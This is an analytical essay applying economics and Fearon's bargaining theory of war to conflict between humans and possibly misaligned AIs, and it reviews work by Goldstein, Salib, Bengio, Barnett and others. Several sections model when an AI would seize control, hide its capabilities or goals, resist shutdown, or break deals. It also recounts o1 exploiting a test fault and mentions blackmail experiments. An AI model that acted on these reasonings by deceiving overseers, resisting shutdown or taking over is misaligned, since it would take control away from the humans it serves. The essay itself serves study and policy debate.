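where L is labour, including AIs, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, then multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand while land stays fixed cuts the wage in half, unless technology also doubles productivity.

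Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, even as the number of AIs grows. It can't do so for ever, since productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs push wages down towards the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a human. He guesses the chance of wages falling below subsistence is 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125.

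The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful. In his model, which the podcast Justified Posteriors discussed, labour's share of income falls towards zero after AGI, but average wages stay higher than before. A person whose work a machine can do earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Output comes from computing power and human labour, with no fixed supply of land for people and machines to compete for. People can hardly end up poorer under these assumptions because they could always ignore the machines and carry on as before, which they could not do if the machines had bought the farmland.

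People may also keep earning money from things that only people can provide. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans, unlike horses, are poor substitutes for the machines and so can specialise and trade with them. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector", meaning services that customers want from a human being, as one thing that may stay scarce. But this helps mainly while humans own the AIs and have money to spend, because a selfish AI would not pay extra for a human nurse.

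The changes may be much smaller in the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario that still falls well short of full automation. In it, AI makes GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and other wages grow faster.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages may collapse but expect most people to become much richer from investments and government payments. They compare future humans to Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6 per cent of the workforce and receive generous pensions while migrants do most of the work. They estimate that a tenfold rise in US output would pay for a retirement age of 18 and over $150,000 a year for every adult.

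Humans could live very well on income from things they owned and AIs operated, if the AIs had no interests of their own. With selfish AIs, the rivalry over resources would become a rivalry over control. Qatar's citizens are rich because they own the gas and run the state, and its migrant workers can't take either from them. If all human income came from ownership, a selfish AI would gain nothing from human work and a great deal from changing who the owners were.

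### An AI with one data centre and an AI that wants more

The degree of rivalry also depends on what the AI wants. Its preferences are satiable if a modest share of resources almost fully satisfies them, as with an AI that is content with one data centre. They are insatiable if more is always worth having, as with an AI that wants as much computation as it can get.

Say that the contented AI values keeping its data centre at 99 and owning every data centre in the world at 100. If a failed revolt would leave it with nothing, it revolts only if its chance of winning is above 99 per cent. The other AI values every data centre equally. If peace gives it one and victory would give it a million, a chance of winning above one in a million is enough. (An AI could also want more for ever but value each addition less, as most people do with money, and it would be more cautious.)

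The solar system is large enough to hold the contented AI's data centre and leave room for everyone else. But an AI that wants unlimited computation would use the other planets and then ours. Yudkowsky's sunlight argument therefore works only if at least one AI wants unlimited computation, as he acknowledges.

Whether an AI competes with people also depends on which resources it needs. Computation requires electricity, chips and space, but not orchards or schools. If the contented AI worked best in orbit, on solar power, it might never want anything that people use. An insatiable AI's needs would probably affect only the order in which it took resources.

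A contented AI would still be a rival to people over control. If people had a 5 per cent chance of switching it off each year, it would more likely than not be off within 14 years, which gives it a strong reason to interfere with the switch. People could remove most of that reason by guaranteeing its data centre, which would cost them very little. But the AI would have to believe the guarantee, and promises between rivals often fail because they aren't believed.

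Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to count on contented AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it more persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model whose task was to break into another computer program. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found a second fault, used it to restart the program, and had the program print the secret o1 was supposed to steal.

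That shows persistence, but not insatiability. Yudkowsky also cites the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. But Stockfish has no use for a second chessboard, and an AI could likewise go to great lengths to keep its one data centre without wanting another.

He also suggests that a lazy AI might build a servant that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wants. An AI content with one data centre would have to be careful, because a servant with unlimited wants might take the data centre. But the AI might well build a servant that guarded the data centre with unlimited effort, and people trying to switch off the AI would then have to deal with that servant.

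His point about companies is the most convincing. It shows only that a contented AI wouldn't stop developers from building others, not that every selfish AI would be insatiable. If developers built one that wanted unlimited computation, the contented AI would have as much reason to fear it as people would.

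## Why rivals sometimes fight when a bargain would suit both

Step 4 is that the rivalry between a selfish AI and humans will become a fight. Rivals have a reason to avoid fighting, because it destroys some of what they both want. If an AI and a city fight over a power station and wreck a turbine, the winner gets less electricity than the two could have shared. Anyone who predicts a fight therefore has to explain why the two sides wouldn't agree to something close to its likely result and keep the turbine.

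In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational states would ever fight. He set aside wars that irrational leaders start, and wars whose leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He argued that to explain a war, it isn't enough to show that fighting would leave a state better off than it is now, since an agreement might leave both states better off than fighting would.

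### The bargaining range

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, and the AI's share is x and humans' share is 1 − x. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p. Fighting reduces the AI's payoff by c_A and humans' payoff by c_H. The AI then expects p − c_A from a war, and humans expect 1 − p − c_H.

The AI prefers an agreement to war if x is greater than p − c_A. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_H, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_H. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

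p − c_A < x < p + c_H

This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_H, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Suppose an AI and humans are dividing a stake worth 1, and the AI would win a war over it with probability 0.6. Fighting would lose the AI 0.1 and humans 0.2, so the AI can expect 0.5 from war and humans 0.2. Both do better under any agreement that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 and humans the rest. If the AI gets 0.65, each side gets 0.15 more than it could expect from fighting.

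This holds even for a wholly selfish AI. Greater strength would shift the range in the AI's favor but wouldn't remove it. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 1, and the AI would still prefer many agreements to fighting.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer an even chance of the whole stake to a guaranteed half. And they must be able to divide the stake finely enough to find a split that both prefer to fighting.

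The last assumption fails if the stake can't be divided, as with a throne. France and Prussia, for example, went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would rule Spain. But Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the problem with indivisible stakes is really one of trust. Suppose an AI and humans are fighting over a single master key to the world's data centres, and the AI would win a war with probability 0.6. A lottery that gave the AI the key with the same probability would give each side the same chance as a war, without the damage. It would suit even an AI that liked gambling. But the loser of the lottery could fight instead of handing over the key or leaving it with the winner.

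### Hidden strength and bluffing

The two sides may fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.9 and humans put it at 0.3. The AI will accept no less than 0.8, and humans will concede no more than 0.5, so no agreement is acceptable to both.

Rational opponents could in principle compare their evidence until they agreed, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to mislead the other. An AI with a 0.6 chance of winning would get better terms if people believed its chance was 0.9, so people have reason to discount its claims. It may also have to hide its real strengths. If it proved its strength by showing how it could disable a city's power grid, the city's engineers would fix the weakness.

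Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It couldn't persuade the Russians by announcing that its army was good, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

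War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds of winning, because one may not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 0.6 but thinks the harm of war to humans is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.35 of what is at stake. If it demands a share of 0.7, humans will give in either way. If it demands 0.95, they will give in only if the harm is 0.35, and otherwise there will be a war worth 0.5 to the AI. The larger demand has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, slightly better than a certain 0.7, so a rational AI would accept an even chance of war in the hope of better terms.

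Humans can't remove this risk just by saying they would fight, since they would say so whether or not it was true. They need to do something they wouldn't do if they were bluffing, as states do when they mobilise their armies. Such signals are often convincing because they risk starting the war that both sides want to avoid.

### A bargain that one side will later break

Rivals can still fight even when both have perfect information. Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning today but will have a 0.95 chance tomorrow, when a much larger data centre opens. Fighting would do as much damage tomorrow as today, and the two sides can divide the stake only tomorrow.

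By then the AI will expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a war, so it will accept no less in a bargain, and humans will keep at most 0.15. If humans fight today, they can expect 0.2.

| | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The best humans can hope for in a deal tomorrow | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A deal that both would prefer to war today | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Humans attack because of a commitment problem. The AI would gladly promise today to take only 0.7, but humans know it could do better tomorrow by breaking that promise.

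An attack by a side that expects its position to get worse is called preventive. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack by its rival. In the example, humans attack because they can't accept the peace that the AI will be able to impose tomorrow, even though nobody expects a war then.

Humans have reason to attack here because the AI's chance of winning will rise by 0.35, while the two sides would lose only 0.3 in total from a war. Powell finds the same pattern in a wide range of conflicts, including civil wars and coups: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.85, the AI would accept 0.75, and humans could hope to keep 0.25. Humans would then have no reason to attack as long as they expected reasonably good terms.

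The example doesn't let anything change hands today. If the AI could give humans 0.1 today and never take it back, both sides would prefer peace. But giving something up front doesn't help much when most of the stake lies in the future. Fearon also considers rivals who divide a new stake every year. Suppose each stake is worth 1, the winner of a war keeps every stake from then on, and humans value each year at 0.9 of the year before. If they fight in the first year, they expect 0.4 a year, which is worth 4 in total, or 3.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the war. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole of the first year's stake. After that its chance of winning is 0.95, and it can push them down to 0.03 a year, because they would do no better by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.27 to them, less than the 3.8 they expect from war.

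An AI that saw the attack coming might strike sooner. In the one-day example, it gets 0.5 if humans attack. If striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, it would get 0.6 instead. Such an attack is pre-emptive, which means it is made to get in before an attack the other side is about to make. Humans who expected it would have reason to act even earlier.

A large advantage to striking first can cause war even if neither side is getting stronger. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first and 0.4 if humans did. Suppose also that, given the costs of war, the AI would attack unless it got at least 70% of what was at stake, and humans would attack rather than concede more than 60%. No division would then keep both sides from attacking. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot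 the other in the back. An AI and its operators could be in this position, since the operators could delete the AI if it waited, and the AI could copy itself elsewhere if the operators waited.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was great, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

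### Goldstein on war between AI and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He argues that the two sides would be especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning and to face commitment problems.

One reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Developers usually test AIs with standard sets of questions, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Human enemies have often fought each other before and know roughly what weapons the other side has. A war with AIs might be mostly about control of networks and information, and there is little experience of that. Some existing weapons, such as nerve gas, would also have no effect on a server. Engineers can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings,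 and AIs may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their tests.

Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone needn't lead to war, because both sides might be equally unsure and estimate the same odds. But an AI might analyse the evidence by different methods and reach different odds. People who assume AIs will always be obedient tools might also consider their own victory certain, and not realise there is anyone to bargain with. Fearon holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he would not call this a disagreement between fully rational parties, but it could still start a war.

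Goldstein's argument about commitment seems stronger to me, because it applies even if both sides understand each other perfectly. AIs tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly design better AIs. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor rather than wait to see what Iraq could do with nuclear weapons.

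Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. An agreement between humans and an AI to keep an off switch would weaken the AI, while an agreement to let it improve itself would strengthen it. Fearon gives a similar example from 1939, when Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

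Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power. The worked example suggests that this is too pessimistic. A limited shift is compatible with peace if it is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the example, that means the AI's chance of winning can rise to no more than 0.9. Ensuring that it rises no further is the harder problem.

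### Limits on a war

Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to contain once it had begun. Enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 0.4q, and fighting without limits is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is greater than one half. Each side therefore has to be fairly confident that the other will hold back, and that confidence normally comes from focal points.

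Many of these lines may not exist between humans and AIs. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that we could spare in return for their sparing ours. Their data centres may be in human cities, so it would be hard to attack them without killing people.

Fearon is less worried about games like Goldstein's, because he thinks two states that would both gain from restraint should be able to arrange it by talking. This is a good reply, especially since a language model trained on human writing would know about the Geneva Conventions, but talking helps only if both sides gain from restraint. An AI with no civilians of its own might lose nothing by attacking ours, and then Goldstein's game would not apply.

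### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests a remedy for each cause of war. Better tests, war games and research into how AIs work internally would help the two sides agree about each side's chances of winning a war. Limits on how fast AIs improve would reduce shifts in power. Giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, would create a border that both sides could respect. Goldstein also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists" for military actions. In his version, each human city might be matched with a computing cluster that the AIs would lose if they attacked that city. He also recommends trade with AIs and political rights for them.

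Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein suggests giving AIs very different designs so that they find it hard to organise against us, but giving them a state of their own would help them organise. Better measurement might also backfire. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. Similarly, if an accurate test showed that an AI was about to become far stronger, people would have a reason to attack at once.

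Limiting the growth of AI power looks more promising, because it would directly address the cause of the commitment problem. The AI might even want such a limit. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. In the example, an AI that limited its chance of winning to 0.85 could expect at least 0.75 from a peaceful deal, instead of 0.5 from a war today.

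But it would have to prove that the limit was real. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a country with powerful AI could reassure other countries, lists verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves in ways that humans can't, for instance by letting each other check the program that decides how they will bargain. This could solve some commitment problems between AIs, but it would help humans only if we could check the program too. Two AIs that irrevocably demanded 50 and 70 per cent of the same resource could still end up fighting.

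### Deals that last until the AI can win

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that humans could make a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wanted to preserve itself but was too weak to overpower us. They think the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. In their view, agreements between humans tend to hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but this balance ends if one finds a reliable way to destroy its rival first.

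This argument shows that the original terms are unlikely to last, but not that the AI would attack. In Fearon's model, a stronger AI can demand a better deal instead. Even if it were certain to win, losing 0.1 in the war would leave it with 0.9, so it would rather accept 0.95 peacefully. Bengio and colleagues still need to explain why no new deal would satisfy it.

An AI that puts its own survival above everything else might want to eliminate humans to guarantee that we could never switch it off. We could try to satisfy it by giving up every means of switching it off, but then we would avoid a war only by surrendering control.

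Bengio and colleagues also point out that an AI might act early, even if it wasn't sure of success, if it knew a new version was about to replace it. The AI would then be the declining power, with the same motive for a preventive attack that humans had in the example. An AI that expected to become stronger would instead have reason to hide its goals and progress until it was ready, because people who learned how strong it would soon be might switch it off while they still could. They would lose far less by doing that than by fighting a war. If their losses fell from 0.2 to 0.02, an expected rise of just over 0.12 in the AI's chance of winning would be enough to make them act.

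Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion. His AI earns a reward in every period until humans shut it down, but it can accept a one-off loss to seize control and remove that risk. Suppose the reward is 1, the AI values each period at 0.99 of the one before, and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per period. Obedience is then worth about 50 to the AI and a takeover is worth 99 minus the one-off loss, so the AI takes over if that loss is below about 49. Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if taking over leaves the AI no worse off than obeying, since rational humans would foresee the takeover and try to shut the AI down first.

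But this calculation assumes that takeovers always succeed and that the risk of shutdown is fixed, although humans could offer to reduce it. If they cut it to 0.1 per cent per period, obedience would be worth about 91, and the AI would gain from a takeover only if it lost less than about 8 in the process. Saklakov has shown when an AI would prefer fighting to one particular peace, but Fearon's argument implies that he would also need to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a better one. He could reply that the commitment problem would prevent this, because the AI would have no reason to trust the offer.

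### More than two sides, and very unequal ones

All of these models treat AI and humanity as two unified sides, which they may never be. Goldstein replies that AIs could organise themselves by voting online and pooling money, or could fight a guerrilla war without any government. So AIs could fight without being fully united, but some might help people, and some people might help AIs. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to predict a significant risk of pre-emptive war between human states as one of them comes close to building superintelligence.

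Divisions also make promises harder to keep. A government that guarantees an AI's data centre can't bind a foreign government, or even its own successors. The AI also can't make promises for the next model its makers train. So this objection weakens the simple picture of humans against machines, but gives little reason to expect peace.

Differences in strength pose a more serious problem for the model. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, since people who step on ant-hills don't weigh the losses they might suffer in a war with the ants. Suppose an AI had a 0.99 chance of winning and would lose only 0.001 of the value at stake by fighting. It would accept no less than 0.989, leaving humans with about 1 per cent. There might never be a real war, because people would either give in or lose almost immediately.

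A peaceful agreement might then be very bad for us. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this could be less than they had before AI existed. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them as well off as before only while it needs something they supply or they can do it enough damage. He assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Barnett has argued, however, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. That may be true if it doesn't want our land or energy and doesn't fear us.

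The argument about power shifts survives these objections better than the rest of the case for step 4. It requires only a period when an AI isn't yet sure of winning but will soon be much stronger, and neither side can make a promise the other believes. Humans and AIs don't have to be unified or stay equally strong for long. Even under these conditions, war isn't certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

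If an AI got through this period without a fight, it might become so strong that people gave up control because they had no hope of resisting. Step 4 would then be false, but humanity would still have lost control of its future against its will.

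## Whether deals or legal rights could keep the peace

If an AI and humans would fight only because neither can trust the other's promises, courts might prevent the fight by enforcing those promises, as they do when strangers sell each other houses. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who applied Fearon's theory of war to AI. Since they want to protect humans, their case depends on how an AI responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious.

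### Attack or ignore

Under present law, an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company often has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals is worth less to it than one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has reason to resist, and because police and governments would back the owner, it also has reason to disable humans in general. A shutdown that benefits the company therefore exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

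They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. For humans, attacking means deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AI. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops humans from interfering.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

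If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

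The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters, but that order is open to dispute. If a war would destroy so much that beating a passive opponent was worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. That might be true if AIs ran our factories and we maintained their servers. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

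### A bare right not to be deleted

People who worry about AI suffering usually want to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding owners to delete them without good reason. Salib and Goldstein think this wouldn't keep the peace by itself, because humans could still make the AI work for them all day. In their example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. But if humans left it alone, it would get 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking, so humans would be safe only while they exploited it.

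Small changes to the numbers can destroy even this peace. Suppose beating a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans who exploit an obedient AI then have at most 3,999 to divide. They must give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling, but they would rather leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000 themselves. Those two shares add up to more than 4,000, so no split works.

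The AI would also have reason to doubt that its protection would last. Anything the right secures for the AI is something humans could otherwise have taken, so they will be tempted to withdraw the right, especially if they expect the AI to grow stronger. An AI that foresees this faces the same incentives as in the first game.

### Vaccines for computing time

Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts between humans and AIs. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If either side cheats, a court can make it pay damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in.

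In the model, each side gains 3 from an exchange, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and if the two sides keep trading instead, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges.

The AI needs property rights because without them its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue over harm because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you is closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of what happens without such protection. The Inquisition seized the assets of the merchants it imprisoned, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they might never recover their money.

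Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose each side gets 6,000 from trading if the other keeps the peace and nothing if the other attacks, while attacking gets it 5,000 or 1,000 in the same two cases. Trading is then better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, the probability need only be above one sixth. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights before AIs become dangerous. Humans would then be paying for work they could have taken for free, which would be better evidence than a promise that they intend to keep the peace.

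They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about people, but an advanced AI might be able to run the whole economy without humans, whereas none of these groups could have run it without the others.

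### How long the AI expects to trade

Salib and Goldstein add up the gains from trade as if an AI cared equally about gains at any time. They say that allowing for impatience would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the AI is very patient. If it values each exchange at δ times the one before, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at least 80 per cent as much as this year's. More frequent exchanges would lower that percentage.

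A risk of deletion has the same effect as impatience. On these numbers, a perfectly patient AI that saw a 30 per cent chance of its owner deleting it within a year should attack. A known end date is worse, because if both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would gain by attacking just before it. Each would foresee this and attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end. A company that announced a model's retirement date would therefore give the model a reason to attack, unless the model expected to keep something afterwards.

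I think a more serious problem is that, in the model, the victor gains from conquest only once, while traders gain from every exchange. An AI that seized the world's power stations could go on using them. If they brought it 4 units in the time one exchange takes, trade at 3 units per exchange would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein's best answer is Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable. They think it could hold for a long time if AIs are short of advanced chips, which people don't need to live, but they concede that it fails if AIs are short of energy.

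### Many AIs and many humans

The game has only two players, which Salib and Goldstein suggest may be realistic at first, because copies of one powerful AI that shared a goal could act as a single agent. But copies don't always share a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to tell whether they are partners or competitors, and a court would have to decide which of them owned the money in "Claude's" bank account.

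Repeated dealings keep people honest partly because cheats get a bad reputation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may never build a stable reputation, and there may be nothing to hold it to its promises. A fine won't deter an agent that will soon stop running if the debt ends with it. A fine might deter the agent if a company or fund would outlive it and pay its debts, and the agent cared what happened to that company or fund.

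With many parties, it also matters which humans have something to sell. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. If only one country made the best chips, it might do very well from trade with AIs while its neighbours gained nothing. Competition between AIs for human help raises the price, but not above what the help is worth to the AIs.

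AIs that break the law might also outcompete those that obey it. In Mohseni's model, AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that an aligned AI leaves humans 10 per cent of its resources and a misaligned one leaves nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, so misaligned AIs keep less on average than aligned ones. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. Once more than a third of the AIs are misaligned, the expected penalty falls below 10 per cent and they take over the population.

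### Paying a misaligned AI

A company could also make a deal with a particular AI without waiting for the law to change. Suppose an AI secretly has goals of its own. It values escaping at 100 and getting caught at 0, and puts its chance of escaping at 10 per cent, so trying is worth 10. The company offers it computing time worth 20 if it reveals its goals and helps find similar faults in other models. The AI should accept if it thinks the company is more than 50 per cent likely to pay. An AI with satiable preferences is easier to win over. If it valued the same payment at 90, it would accept at any chance above about 11 per cent.

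But the AI has good reasons not to believe the offer. Researchers often put models in invented situations, as they did in the blackmail experiments, so the offer may be another test. The company controls what the AI sees and remembers, and could delete it as soon as it confessed. A right to enforce contracts would help only if the AI could reach a court. To make the offer more credible, the company could pay part of the money in advance or give it to an independent trustee. It would also have to stop making fake offers in tests, since each one makes the next real offer harder to believe.

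*How to Count AIs* describes an arrangement that needs less trust. An AI running a kind of corporation could give broad powers only to AIs that shared its aims. It could employ badly misaligned ones for limited tasks and let them use a small share of the corporation's resources for their own purposes. If it paid them as they worked, neither side would owe the other much.

Honest disclosure is especially valuable because humans may not otherwise know how capable an AI is. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by hiding its abilities, provided that it sacrifices little by doing so and tests are unlikely to expose it. Even an aligned AI may hide its abilities if it wants to keep working. Rewarding disclosure would work only if the reward made up for the risk of being halted.

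Humans also need to believe the AI's promises. Engineers might eventually build AIs that can prove they will keep a promise, such as one to deliver a vaccine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability is "dual-use", because it would also help with extortion. For example, an AI could prove that it would release a virus unless we paid.

### Getting rich enough to win

The most obvious danger of letting AIs own property is that they could save up for a war. Salib and Goldstein, who take this seriously, divide AIs into those that humans can reliably control, those that could defeat us with almost no losses, and those in between. They think rights would make little difference to the weakest AIs, and none to the strongest, which would have no need to trade. The danger is that an AI in the middle group could trade peacefully while humans might still have a fair chance in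 a war, then attack once it could win easily.

They reply that without rights, this AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst rights postpone the war. That follows if the first game is right and attacking is the AI's best choice by default. But if the AI would otherwise have kept working because rebellion was too risky, letting it own property could create a new danger.

One proposal would reduce the risk by attaching duties to AIs' legal rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to record how it used its computing power. A court would set penalties by how much closer an offence brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if nobody had yet come to harm. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. Humans could also preserve their ability to make war damaging to an AI. Even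 an unreliable off switch would help, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose.

Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would quickly unite to take away AIs' rights. This seems right, but it makes the promise of rights less credible, because a peaceful AI would have to worry about losing its own rights for another AI's crime.

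### Bengio's hostile aliens

Yoshua Bengio opposes giving AIs rights. He argues, as Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, that models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". If an alien species arrived and turned out to have bad intentions towards us, he suggests, we would defend our lives rather than offer the aliens citizenship. Landymore notes that the experiments, which include the shutdown and blackmail tests, don't suggest that the models are sentient.

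Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs far fewer rights than citizens have. American courts, for example, enforce the contracts of foreign companies even though those companies can't vote. If the aliens were too strong to defeat without heavy losses but wanted something we could sell, trading with them might be the best way to protect our lives.

Bengio's point about shutdown is harder to answer. A right to sue over deliberate destruction would discourage people from destroying even dangerous AIs. The law could let operators switch an AI off at once, as long as they kept a copy that a court could order them to restart. But an AI in the middle of something urgent would still have reason to resist being switched off, and operators who feared a lawsuit might wait too long.

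Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino made a related argument in *Science* in 2025. As *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* recounts, they expect many people to come to believe that AIs are conscious, whether or not they are, and to want to give them rights like ours. Our laws assume that people die and can't duplicate themselves, so it is unclear what equal treatment would mean for an AI that can copy itself and need not die. If each copy had a vote, an AI could win an election by copying itself. Bengio and Elmoznino also fear that a right to survive would hamper safety measures. They observe that nuclear disarmament is difficult even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist. They recommend building AIs that seem and work more like tools until we understand these problems better.

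### When protecting humans may wrong the AI

*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* supports that recommendation but adds that refusing rights is risky too. A misaligned AI with no protection has less reason to cooperate with us. If it is also conscious, and its interests matter as much as a human's, we may be mistreating it severely. A right to survive needn't be absolute. We may kill a person in self-defence, but not if the threat is minor or we could stop it more gently. The same limit on self-defence could apply to a conscious AI, though the essay acknowledges that respecting it might leave less margin for error.

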